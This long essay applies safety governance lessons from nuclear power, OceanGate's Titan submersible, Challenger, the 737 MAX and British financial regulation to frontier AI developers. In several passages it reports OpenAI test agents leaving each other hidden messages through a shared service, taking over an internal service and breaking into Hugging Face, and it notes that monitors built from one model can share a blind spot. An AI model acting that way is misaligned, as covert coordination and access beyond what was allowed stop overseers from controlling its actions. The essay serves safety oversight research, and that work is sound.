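For most of INPO's early years, utilities were regional monopolies, so a utility in Ohio lost nothing by telling one in Georgia how it maintained its pumps. Deregulation later made some of them competitors, but they have kept sharing safety information. INPO's members agree not to use this information for commercial advantage, and they keep data on power markets to themselves. Some competition is therefore compatible with this kind of inspection.

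AI developers compete much more directly than nuclear operators do, and their safety information is harder to separate from their trade secrets. An engineer from Google who spent two weeks examining OpenAI's training runs would learn things that Google could use. A standards body could employ its own inspectors and bar them from working for a developer for some time afterwards. It could also share incident reports without details of how a company trained the model. Without revealing anything about its research methods, OpenAI could have warned its competitors in June 2026 that agents were leaving each other messages in a shared software service.

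Safety is also more reliably profitable in nuclear power than in AI development. An INPO executive says in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) that even a simple emergency shutdown costs a plant about $10 million, so a well-run plant tends to be both safer and more profitable. Better containment can save an AI developer from an expensive incident, but a careful review may also delay it by weeks in a race with its rivals. Peer pressure among chief executives will work less well when they all have the same reason to hurry.

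#### A regulator behind the industry body

Peach Bottom is the best evidence for this condition, and the young companies designing new kinds of reactor provide more. Camacho reported in April 2026 that only one of the nine in a federal pilot programme had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo hopes to join, while an adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit fully without knowing how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. Most of these companies have never run a plant, so they can fairly ask whether INPO's methods suit them. But like AI start-ups, they see the burden of inspection before the benefits.

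The regulator may also inspect less because the industry body seems to be doing well. In 1982 the NRC cut its special inspections of plant management from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work. The auditors found in 1991 that the NRC was not relying on INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. In 2026 the NRC again planned fewer inspections, and its chairman, Ho Nieh, justified this partly by citing the strength of the industry's own safety culture. But if INPO's influence depends on the NRC, weaker federal inspection could eventually weaken INPO too.

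The planned AI standards authority would start without such a regulator, so a developer could ignore its findings much as Philadelphia Electric ignored INPO's until 1987. David Robinson's call for nuclear-style safeguards at OpenAI referred to backup inside a plant, but nuclear operators also know that a government agency can close the plant if the backup fails. Neither California nor the EU has clear authority to stop a dangerous test of an unreleased AI model.

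## The Titan submersible: a company that declined certification

Operators of deep-diving submersibles can also use independent inspectors, but no international rule requires them to. On 18 June 2023 Titan, a submersible built and run by the American company OceanGate, imploded 3,346 metres down on its way to the wreck of the *Titanic*. All five people aboard died, including the pilot, OceanGate's chief executive Stockton Rush. According to William Kohnen, a submersible expert interviewed in ON&T's *TAKE 5*, ten submersibles in the world could reach the wreck, and only Titan lacked independent certification.

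The fullest account of the disaster is the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025). Its investigators called the deaths preventable and placed most of the blame on OceanGate's failure to follow established engineering practice, though they also criticised the Coast Guard's rules. Rush died in the implosion and could not answer their criticisms, but they had his recordings, the company's emails and data from Titan's sensors.

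### What classification involves

The shipping industry calls this kind of certification "classification". A classification society, such as the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) or DNV, publishes technical rules, checks a vessel's design against them, and inspects the vessel during construction and regularly afterwards. The rules can be detailed. An ABS engineer told the Coast Guard's investigators that a carbon fibre hull should be kept in a ventilated place, out of the sun, at 60 to 90°F.

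OceanGate knew the certification system well, because its first submersible, Antipodes, had ABS certification. Titan's hull made it harder to certify. Most deep-diving submersibles have a spherical hull of steel or titanium, which spreads the pressure evenly but typically holds no more than three people. OceanGate wanted room for five, so it built a carbon fibre cylinder with titanium ends.

OceanGate defended its decision in *Why Isn't Titan Classed?* (2019). It argued that approval of a new design could take years because no standards existed for it, and that educating outsiders about every innovation before testing it was "anathema to rapid innovation". It also pointed out that most accidents at sea result from operators' mistakes, which classification does not assess. The company claimed that Titan's sensors would detect a damaged hull in time for the crew to surface safely.

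Approval would probably have been slow, but much of the time would have gone on tests Titan needed anyway. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* found that OceanGate never checked whether the finished carbon fibre was as strong as its designers had assumed. The company therefore did not know how many dives the hull could survive. The NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) also criticised OceanGate's engineering process as inadequate.

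Other companies had obtained certification for new designs. In *Statement of Patrick Lahey* (2023), Lahey told Congress that DNV's engineers had been essential to the success of his company's Triton 36K/2, a novel submersible for extreme depths. Lahey sells certified submersibles, so he had an interest in defending the system, and the Triton's titanium hull was a more familiar design than Titan's, but his example still shows that a classification society could approve an ambitious craft.

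OceanGate was right that classification does not ensure good operation. But that is a reason to add checks on operators, and OceanGate had very few of those either.

### How OceanGate avoided the rules

Under American law, a submersible that carries even one paying passenger needs a Coast Guard certificate. The Coast Guard limited certified craft to a depth of 150 feet, about as deep as emergency divers could go, so OceanGate was unlikely to get a certificate for dives to the *Titanic*. But research vessels were exempt from most of the rules. OceanGate called its customers "citizen scientists" and later "mission specialists", and routed some of their payments through a non-profit foundation. By 2022 a place on a *Titanic* dive cost $250,000.

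Local Coast Guard offices disagreed about whether this was legal. The Miami office said that OceanGate could take only students on accredited oceanography courses, so the company returned to San Francisco, where officials had approved its earlier dives. For Titan, OceanGate did not apply for a passenger certificate or a research exemption, and it did not register the submersible in any country. In 2019 Bahamian officials told OceanGate that they would register a submersible only if it had classification, and they heard no more about it. Two years later, a lawyer for the company told an American federal court that Titan was registered in the Bahamas.

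The U.S. Coast Guard concluded that Titan was subject to American law because an American company owned it. OceanGate had therefore broken compulsory rules as well as declining a voluntary certificate. In 2017 an employee who was also a Coast Guard reservist had already warned Rush that the planned dives would be illegal. According to the reservist, Rush replied that he would operate in international waters and would "buy a congressman" if the Coast Guard ever confronted him.

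Titan's expeditions left from St. John's, Canada. Smellie (2026) reported in *Safety board report says Titan submersible operated with no federal oversight* that Canada's transport department knew this but did not oversee the expeditions. Officials did not know that Titan was unregistered, and few had heard of the department's own 2005 policy on passenger submersibles.

### The warnings of 2018

David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, was responsible for the safety of crew and customers. In January 2018, as the engineers prepared to hand over the first version of Titan to his department, he inspected it and listed 26 components that needed correction or further attention. He also wanted more tests of the hull.

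Rush and other senior staff met Lochridge the next day for two hours, and Rush recorded the conversation. Rush said OceanGate had hired Lochridge for his careful approach to safety, but that this was now "fundamentally opposite" to the approach Rush wanted to take. The company dismissed Lochridge four days later. Its letter gave the disagreement over the hull as the reason, so the facts are much clearer than in OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers.

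A chief executive and a safety manager can honestly disagree about engineering, and Rush could have asked an independent engineer to settle the question. Instead he dismissed Lochridge, which showed the remaining staff that they might be dismissed too if they objected.

In February, Lochridge complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, that OceanGate had retaliated against him. OceanGate sued him, partly for giving OSHA confidential information. The OSHA investigator later called the lawsuit "a big red flag", but he had a large backlog and never started the investigation. He emailed the Coast Guard about the complaint, but a forensic search years later found that the intended recipient had not received it. Lochridge withdrew his complaint in December because of the emotional toll of the legal fight and the lack of progress.

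The U.S. Coast Guard called this a missed opportunity, since early intervention might have led OceanGate to comply with the rules or abandon the *Titanic* dives. That is uncertain because the Coast Guard had little expertise in submersibles, and Lochridge had inspected the first hull, which OceanGate replaced before the fatal dive. But an inquiry in 2018 could at least have revealed that the company planned to take paying customers down in an uncertified craft. OSHA now sends such complaints to a shared Coast Guard mailbox that duty staff monitor.

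People outside the company were worried too. In March 2018 Kohnen, who chaired the submersibles committee of the Marine Technology Society, a professional association, drafted a letter warning Rush that OceanGate's "experimental" approach could have catastrophic results. The Coast Guard counted more than 20 signatories, while the *New York Times* counted more than three dozen, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OceanGate was warned of potential ‘catastrophic’ problems with Titanic mission*. OceanGate had advertised that Titan would meet or exceed DNV's safety standards, which the signatories called "misleading to the public", the Washington Examiner reported.

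The society's board thought such a letter fell outside its rules, so the society never formally sent it, but Rush received a draft. He and Kohnen "agreed to disagree" about the technical points, according to the Marine Technology Society's *Message From MTS Leadership* (2023). Rush also told Kohnen that he was leaving the association, and Kohnen replied that Rush could not leave because he had never paid to join. The experts could appeal to Rush's sense of responsibility, but they could not stop him.

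### How Rush came to decide alone

In 2019 Tony Nissen, the director of engineering, stopped Rush for a time by refusing to approve that year's *Titanic* expedition because sensor data suggested a problem with the hull. In May, staff found a large crack in it. OceanGate cancelled the expedition but told customers only about difficulties with the support ship. Rush dismissed Nissen soon afterwards. According to Nissen, Rush said that someone other than himself had to take responsibility for the hull.

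By the summer of 2023, nobody at OceanGate was in a position to refuse as Nissen had. The last director of engineering had left early that year because he thought the company was compromising safety too much, and Rush did not replace him. The company's safety manual called for a director of safety, but investigators could not find anyone who had held the post, and several employees regarded Rush as the safety officer by default. He was also the chief pilot and a major investor, and he lent the company $1.85 million in the year before the accident.

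According to the manual, a mission director could cancel a dive if conditions were unsafe, but Rush often overruled the director. In July 2021, Titan was near the *Titanic* and could not release the weights it had to shed to rise. The mission director repeatedly told the crew to drop the whole weight tray. Rush objected because there was no spare for later dives. He proposed waiting on the sea floor for up to 24 hours until corroding metal parts released the emergency weights. He relented only after the crew had shed some weights without losing the tray.

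OceanGate's six-member board rarely challenged Rush, who controlled most of what the directors learned. One director, a retired Coast Guard admiral, said Rush rarely sought their advice, and could not recall any director objecting to a plan at a meeting. The company had publicised the admiral's regulatory expertise, but he told investigators that he had none. He still considered Rush a hero, so fear of dismissal may not be the only reason people failed to challenge Rush.

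The Transportation Safety Board of Canada similarly concluded that OceanGate's structure and internal power dynamics had hindered its risk management. Rush's knowledge from one role could have been useful in another, but combining the roles meant that the person who wanted a dive to go ahead also decided whether it was safe.

### The bang in July 2022

On 15 July 2022, as Titan approached the surface after a dive to the *Titanic*, people inside it and in a small boat nearby heard a loud bang. The sensors recorded a burst of noise and a sudden change in strain, a measure of how much the hull was deforming. The director of engineering noticed the change and told Rush, who decided that Titan had merely shifted in its frame. Staff inspected the outside and found no damage, but a liner and a protective coating hid most of the hull.

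Investigators concluded that layers of the carbon fibre had separated. OceanGate had plotted the strain against time, which obscured the damage. When investigators plotted the same figures against depth, they saw that the hull responded differently to pressure on the next three dives. OceanGate could have discovered this with the equipment it had, but it needed an engineer who understood carbon fibre, and a classification society might have supplied one.

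The company had promoted its sensors as a better safeguard than classification, but three of the eight acoustic sensors were not working that summer. The company had also never tested whether the system would reliably give the crew enough warning to surface.

Titan went down almost 3,000 metres or further on all three dives after the bang, and came back each time. This may have strengthened Rush's belief that nothing was wrong, which would be a clear example of the normalisation of deviance. Rush had often said that new noises from a hull that had gone quiet would be a sign of danger, but he kept using Titan after it made such noises.

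A contractor passed on customers' concerns about the bang, along with several of her own. By her account, a senior manager told her she had a bad attitude and lacked "an explorer mindset", and the company sent her home before her contract ended. The U.S. Coast Guard listed OceanGate's "toxic" workplace among the main causes of the disaster, because dismissals and the threat of them discouraged people from speaking up.

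OceanGate was also running out of money. It spent customers' fees as they arrived, so it could not easily refund a cancelled trip, and it asked employees to go without pay for a time. It left Titan outdoors in Newfoundland for more than six months, where the submersible repeatedly froze and thawed, and did not buy a cover it was offered for $1,750. For 2023 it chartered a cheaper ship that had to tow Titan through the open sea, which made inspections difficult and probably caused further damage. The dive on 18 June was Titan's first deep dive of the year.

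### When the riskiest company can opt out

Classification would probably have kept customers out of Titan until OceanGate had tested the hull far more thoroughly. Certified submersibles had a strong safety record, which the U.S. Coast Guard attributed partly to the industry's established practices. How much certification contributed is not clear from this record, because the industry is small and many operators are very experienced. The standards could not protect Titan's passengers, however, because OceanGate had declined to follow them.

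Under any voluntary standard, including AI developers' safety commitments, the company with the most doubtful design has the strongest reason to avoid inspection. Average compliance can therefore look reassuring while the greatest danger comes from a company that opted out.

OceanGate's customers could not easily make up for the lack of an inspector. They signed a waiver that mentioned death nine times and stated that no regulator had certified Titan. In the 2023 version, OceanGate wrote that Titan had made "fewer than 90 dives", but the current hull had made only 35, and the rest were made by an earlier hull that had cracked. The customers knew they were taking a risk but lacked the information to judge its size.

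OceanGate was an extreme company, so its history is poor evidence of how most small firms behave. Few chief executives pilot their own experimental craft, and Rush's willingness to do so suggests he believed in Titan. Compulsory certification also has to be workable for new designs. Submersible companies told investigators that the Coast Guard's 150-foot limit discouraged new passenger services and may have encouraged operators to ignore the rules. The chair of the investigation called for stronger oversight and "clear options" for companies with new ideas, according to the BBC's *Titan implosion that killed all five on board was 'preventable', says report*.

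The Coast Guard's investigators recommended requiring American submersibles that carry anyone except their owner to meet the standards of a recognised classification society. They also wanted the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, to make its guidelines for passenger submersibles compulsory. In April 2026, almost three years after the accident, Canada's transport department published requirements in a bulletin that it cannot enforce. In June, the Transportation Safety Board of Canada recommended making the international guidelines binding on every crewed submersible that operates in Canadian waters or uses a Canadian support ship. Such a rule would have covered Titan, whose support ship was Canadian.

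## Do lessons from other industries carry over?

After an accident, engineers can examine a reactor valve or a piece of a submersible's hull to see what failed. An AI model is much harder to examine, and its developer may have replaced it before an inquiry ends. Safety practices from older industries could still suit AI developers if accidents in those industries resulted more from how people organised their work than from the machinery.

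*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that lessons from other industries usually carry over. It traces Chernobyl partly to a rushed building programme, and the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank partly to a culture that rejected unwelcome findings. Any organisation can have these problems.

They also give the example of site reliability engineering, a practice at large technology companies in which managers agree in advance how much downtime a service may have. Once a service has used up its allowance, new features have to wait. Managers can often overrule this, but must then accept a review of what happened. Companies that constantly change their products can therefore operate under a rule that delays launches. It helps that downtime is easy to measure and costs the company money. The risk that a model will help somebody make a pathogen is hard to measure and may cost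 the company nothing until something goes wrong.

Kroll and colleagues exclude catastrophes caused by hypothetical future AI, though addressing these is a large part of what safety frameworks are meant to do. Their argument is therefore stronger for the systems companies already run than for future ones.

Safety cases have already spread between very different industries. The British nuclear industry formally adopted them in 1965, and carmakers and healthcare organisations now use them, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). OpenAI also plans safety cases for training. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) found researchers quite optimistic about adapting such methods to AI. The wide adoption of safety cases shows that they can be adapted to new industries, but not that they prevent accidents.

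### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalisation of deviance in a 1996 study of the *Challenger* disaster. After several flights, engineers found erosion in the O-rings, the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. They recorded the damage openly, but the shuttle returned safely each time, and they gradually came to treat the erosion as acceptable.

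On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters for the space shuttle *Challenger*, argued against launching the next morning because the forecast was below freezing and the boosters' seals might fail in the cold. Managers overruled them. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that engineers once had to show that a flight was safe, but by the time of the Challenger launch in 1986, anyone who wanted to stop a flight had to show that it was dangerous. The people who approved the launch sincerely believed it was safe.

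The shuttle's 24 flights without losing a crew gave them little reason for that belief. If every launch had carried a one-in-25 chance of disaster, 24 successes in a row would still have happened more than a third of the time. An AI developer that has released 24 models without a catastrophe has equally weak evidence of safety, and weaker still if each model is more capable than the last.

### Evidence about AI companies or an analogy?

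Barkett and colleagues compare AI development with the *Challenger* disaster, the Three Mile Island accident and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAXs in October 2018 and March 2019. Boeing had put larger engines on an old design and added software that could push the nose down to compensate for the change in handling. During development, Boeing gave the software more control and let it rely on a single sensor. In both crashes, faulty readings made the software push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not overcome it. Boeing employees had done much of the certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, and managers at the agency had overruled concerns raised by its own engineers.

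From these cases and earlier research, Barkett and colleagues take four mechanisms and look for each at AI companies:

| Mechanism | Historical example | Proposed counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to produce | NASA's launch schedule had slipped several times | Competition makes safety tests look like delays |
| False assurance from past success | Each safe flight made the next approval easier | Good test scores and uneventful releases count as proof of safety |
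| Information trapped in parts of an organisation | Operators at Three Mile Island handled small faults informally | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on a release |
| Weakening of independent oversight | Boeing staff certified Boeing's aircraft | Companies write, apply and enforce their own frameworks |

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their paper offers an analogy rather than proof. They point to the resignations of safety researchers and the repeated revision of safety frameworks, but accept that companies learning under difficult conditions might produce the same record. All three of their historical cases ended in disaster, so the cases cannot show how often organisations under similar pressure stay safe.

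The fourth mechanism fits AI least well. Oversight of Boeing weakened over decades, whereas AI developers started with almost no oversight and have faced more since 2025. Deviance also requires an existing rule, so a company that never promised to test its internal models is not deviating when it fails to test one, even if that is unwise.

To get better evidence, Barkett and colleagues propose that researchers collect every revision of the companies' safety frameworks and check what happened before each one. Changes should follow new safety findings if companies are learning, but competitors' moves if standards are drifting, in which case the wording should also become more permissive.

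This would be worth doing, but individual revisions may be hard to classify. Anthropic, for example, cited both the limits of its tests and its competitors' behaviour when it dropped its unconditional promise to pause. Competitors also release models so often that almost any revision will come soon after a release. The results would be more convincing if the people judging whether a change was permissive did not know when the company made it.

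For now, the paper is most useful as a guide to what companies should monitor. A developer could record every exception to its rules and have someone outside the project review the list each quarter. If the same exception keeps appearing, either the rule is wrong or the staff have stopped following it.

### Are serious accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after Three Mile Island. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand. In a tightly coupled one, a fault spreads before people can intervene.

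Perrow doubted that extra safety devices would help, because they add complexity. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes an example from 1966, when a piece of metal installed as a safety feature in a Michigan reactor broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

Other researchers found organisations that did hazardous work but seemed to avoid such accidents. They studied air traffic control, the US Navy's aircraft carriers and a Californian electricity grid, according to Psych Safety's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*. People in these high-reliability organisations looked for small signs of trouble, duplicated important checks and, in a crisis, let whoever knew most about the problem make decisions.

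*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) criticised both theories. Perrow put nuclear weapons and aircraft among the systems most prone to accidents, but no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident and airliners crash very rarely. His opponents chose to study organisations with good safety records, but that does not show that the practices they observed caused those records. Bourrier (2011) similarly thought each theory applied to far fewer cases than people assumed.

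Research on high reliability is a particularly doubtful guide for AI developers. The organisations in the studies used stable technology that they understood almost completely, and safety was often their main purpose. Air traffic control, for example, had barely changed in 30 years. Frontier developers are closer to the space shuttle programme. According to Dulac and colleagues, that programme had more than 3,000 waivers in place at any time, allowing flights despite unresolved problems.

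Each theory still has practical implications for a developer. Perrow concluded that people should not build systems of this kind if an accident would be catastrophic, and some campaigners want the same for the most advanced AI. A developer that goes ahead anyway should expect containment to fail and remove unnecessary connections. At OpenAI, giving each hacking test its own copy of the shared software service would have removed the route the agents used to communicate, whereas adding another monitor would have left it in place.

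Extra safeguards also help less when the same thing can defeat all of them. Each joint in *Challenger*'s boosters had a second O-ring, which reassured managers, but the failure of the first led to the failure of the second. Two AI monitors built from the same model could likewise be fooled by the same trick.

Research on high reliability supports investing in people, for example by training on-call staff to investigate odd behaviour and practising how to stop a test. Leveson and colleagues qualify this with the example of an aircraft carrier, where even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing because that nearly always makes the situation safer. Junior staff cannot make the opposite decision on their own. An AI developer could similarly let any engineer on duty stop a test but require someone more senior to restart it. The rule would suit research better than products, since suddenly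 withdrawing a model that a hospital relies on could itself cause harm.

### What an internal audit department could look like

Internal audit has existed as a profession since the 1930s and is standard at listed companies and banks. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, set out four choices for an AI developer:

| Choice | Options | Main trade-off |
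|---|---|---|
| Scope | The model, the systems around it, or the company's decision-making | Model audits examine the danger most directly but cost most and go out of date fastest |
| Staffing | Employees, outside specialists, or a mixture | Employees can see secrets more safely, but outsiders look more independent |
| Access | Policies, procedures, interviews and incident records, or technical material such as model weights | More access gives better evidence but increases the risk of leaks |
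| Frequency | Yearly, every three to six months, in response to events, or continuous | More frequent audits stay current but take up more of the safety teams' time |

Gomez and colleagues favour a chief auditor on the company's staff who brings in outside specialists when needed. A young company could also start with a contractor, as the British online bank Monzo did when it outsourced its internal audit in 2018. By 2024, Monzo had moved most of the work in-house.

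An audit's scope and access determine whether it finds anything important. In 2017, hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax through a known flaw it had not fixed. Equifax had a risk register and written incident procedures, and an auditor who looked only at those documents would have been satisfied. At OpenAI, an auditor would have needed the incident records and staff interviews to learn that responders had let a test continue after the alert in June 2026.

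In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) consider internal auditors too close to the company to reassure outsiders on their own, so a developer would still need external auditors.

### How many models could appear between audits?

Suppose a company has one audit a year and releases a new model every two months. It would release six models before the next audit. Gomez and colleagues cite a slower pace, with a major release about every 110 days, which would still mean three or four models between annual audits.

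More frequent checks would reduce the gap but cost more:

| Type of audit | New models between checks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Annual | Up to six | Findings about models may be months out of date |
| Quarterly | One or two | Repeated interviews and requests for documents |
| Review of every new model | One | Six reviews a year, each taking six to eight weeks |
| Continuous, using software | None, for anything the software can check | Specialist staff, monitoring systems and secure storage |

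Reviewing every model would take 36 to 48 weeks of audit work a year. If each review began when the model came out, it would finish shortly before the next release or at the same time. The company could start earlier and delay launches where necessary, or it could limit reviews to models much more capable than the last one. But Brundage and colleagues point out that nobody has agreed how large a change should trigger a new assessment.

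Continuous audit is much faster. Software could check every day that each test has the required monitor and raise an alarm within hours if one is missing. People would still have to judge whether an executive had a good reason to accept a risk. The software would also handle a lot of sensitive data, and someone would have to audit it too.

The figure of six models somewhat overstates the problem, because a new model does not change everything an auditor examines. The same people may have the authority to stop a release all year, while a test of a model's safeguards can go out of date within weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend yearly or half-yearly reviews of how the company makes decisions, extra reviews after major releases and incidents, and automatic checks on whatever changes fastest. This seems a better use of auditors' time than reviewing everything every quarter.

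Even an urgent audit cannot replace the authority to stop work. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face six days after responders discovered that the agents had taken over an internal service. A six-week review would have helped only if the tests had stayed paused until the review finished.

### Making executives personally responsible

Under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, regulators must approve appointments to the most senior posts at a financial firm, and a written statement sets out each person's responsibilities. If the firm breaks the rules in one of those areas, regulators can penalise the manager responsible for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regime has applied to banks since March 2016, insurers since December 2018 and most other financial firms since December 2019, according to the FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report*.

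The main evidence that the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR) changed behaviour comes from an evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. About 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime had a positive effect on individual behaviour, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). However, the survey covered only 120 firms, fewer than 10% of those the authority regulated, as Reid noted in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*. The firms were also answering their own regulator, which gave them a reason to be positive.

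Low enforcement figures could mean that managers behaved better or that firms and regulators were lenient. According to Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report*, firms notified the Prudential Regulation Authority of 16 breaches of conduct rules by senior managers in about four and a half years, although it had approved people for about 7,850 such posts. The authority had not formally rejected any candidate, but firms could withdraw an application before it decided. MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* reported that the Financial Conduct Authority, which also enforces the regime, opened 34 investigations and imposed one fine over a similar period.

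The regime probably made executives more careful about their responsibilities, but nobody has shown how much misconduct it prevented. DLA Piper's *PRA evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* mentions a lack of diversity in recruitment as an unintended consequence. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime* (2025) proposes reducing the burden on firms while keeping the regime's overall effect.

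An AI developer could adopt the written statements immediately. One executive might be responsible for hacking tests, another for internal deployment and a third for the security of model weights. The company would have to decide in advance who was in charge of a test that crossed two areas. The penalties would be harder to copy, because they depend on a regulator. For example, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has clear duties, but no outside authority approves the appointment or can penalise the officer for neglecting those duties.

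Personal responsibility can also discourage people from reporting mistakes. Many high-reliability organisations avoid blaming individuals so that staff will speak openly. Kroll and colleagues warn that companies often blame operators for failures they had little power to prevent. The Uber test driver, for instance, faced criminal charges, while her managers did not. A developer could reduce the conflict between responsibility and openness by protecting employees who report honest mistakes and holding executives responsible for whether the reports lead to action.

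### Where AI development differs

#### Measuring risk

A bank can estimate how much it would lose if interest rates rose. AI developers have no comparable estimate for the risk of a biological attack, so they cannot yet copy rules that depend on such an estimate.

Having the figures does not guarantee good decisions, however. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a test showing that higher interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds, and then changed the model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, losses on bond sales set off the run that destroyed the bank. An auditor could have challenged the change in assumptions without being able to predict interest rates. Similarly, an auditor at an AI company can ask why a team dropped a worrying test result, even if nobody can turn the result into a probability.

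#### Learning from few accidents

Nuclear plants can learn from INPO's large collection of incident reports, but AI developers have disclosed only a few incidents. With so few cases, a developer cannot tell from its accident record whether a new safeguard works.

A frontier AI developer can learn more from near-misses and from failures it creates on purpose, such as switching off a monitor to see whether anyone notices. It can also hold a premortem, in which a team imagines that a project has failed and works out why. This makes it easier for people to voice doubts, but a team can describe only the failures it can imagine.

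#### Changes after approval

Developers can alter a model, its safeguards or the tools it can use after a review. A similar problem arose in aviation when Boeing expanded the role of the 737 MAX's software during development. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI audit should list the conditions it depends on, such as the model's version and safety settings, and become invalid when one of them changes significantly. Aviation and information security already use versions of this rule. AI developers would have to apply it far more often, which is a good reason to automate the checks.

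#### Competition

Competition discourages voluntary measures, but older industries face it too, so their lessons are still relevant to AI developers. Boeing modified the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft partly because Airbus had announced a rival, and banks compete while following compulsory rules. AI developers can borrow practices from such industries, but their competitors are unlikely to adopt the expensive ones unless the law requires every developer to do so.

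#### Harm to outsiders

Nuclear accidents and road tests can also hurt people who never agreed to the risk, whereas OceanGate's passengers signed a waiver. Harm from AI could spread much further, because a stolen or openly released model can run in many places and its developer cannot recall it.

The most important difference is that AI developers may not be able to learn from disasters, which taught older industries many of their lessons. Barkett and colleagues fear that a sufficiently large AI failure might be impossible to recover from, or too hard to understand to learn from. AI developers therefore have more reason than most to put checks in place before the need for them is proven.

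### Practices that depend least on a mature science

Some practices require very little knowledge of how AI models work and no agreed measure of risk. A company can name the person responsible for a decision, record the reasons for it and let staff stop a test without asking permission. It can also require managers to answer safety objections in writing and send unresolved ones to someone outside the project, as Barkett and colleagues recommend.

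*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) suggests protecting staff who raise safety objections by borrowing from bodies such as the US Federal Reserve, whose leaders the president cannot dismiss at will. A developer's board could approve appointments to its safety teams, limit managers' power to remove team members, and give the teams funding that does not depend on the company's growth. Caputo accepts that this would slow some decisions and use resources that could go into products. It could also protect people who do their jobs badly, so the board would still need a way to dismiss them.

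Audits of procedures are also feasible now, as certification under ISO 42001 shows. Numerical risk limits and certificates that a model is safe depend most on science that does not yet exist.

The simpler practices can still become empty rituals. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which appointing someone to argue against a group's plan had limited effect when that person did not really disagree. A safety reviewer needs real doubts, access to the evidence and the authority to delay the work. A company could check this by counting how often objections changed a decision over the past year, and its directors should ask why if none did.
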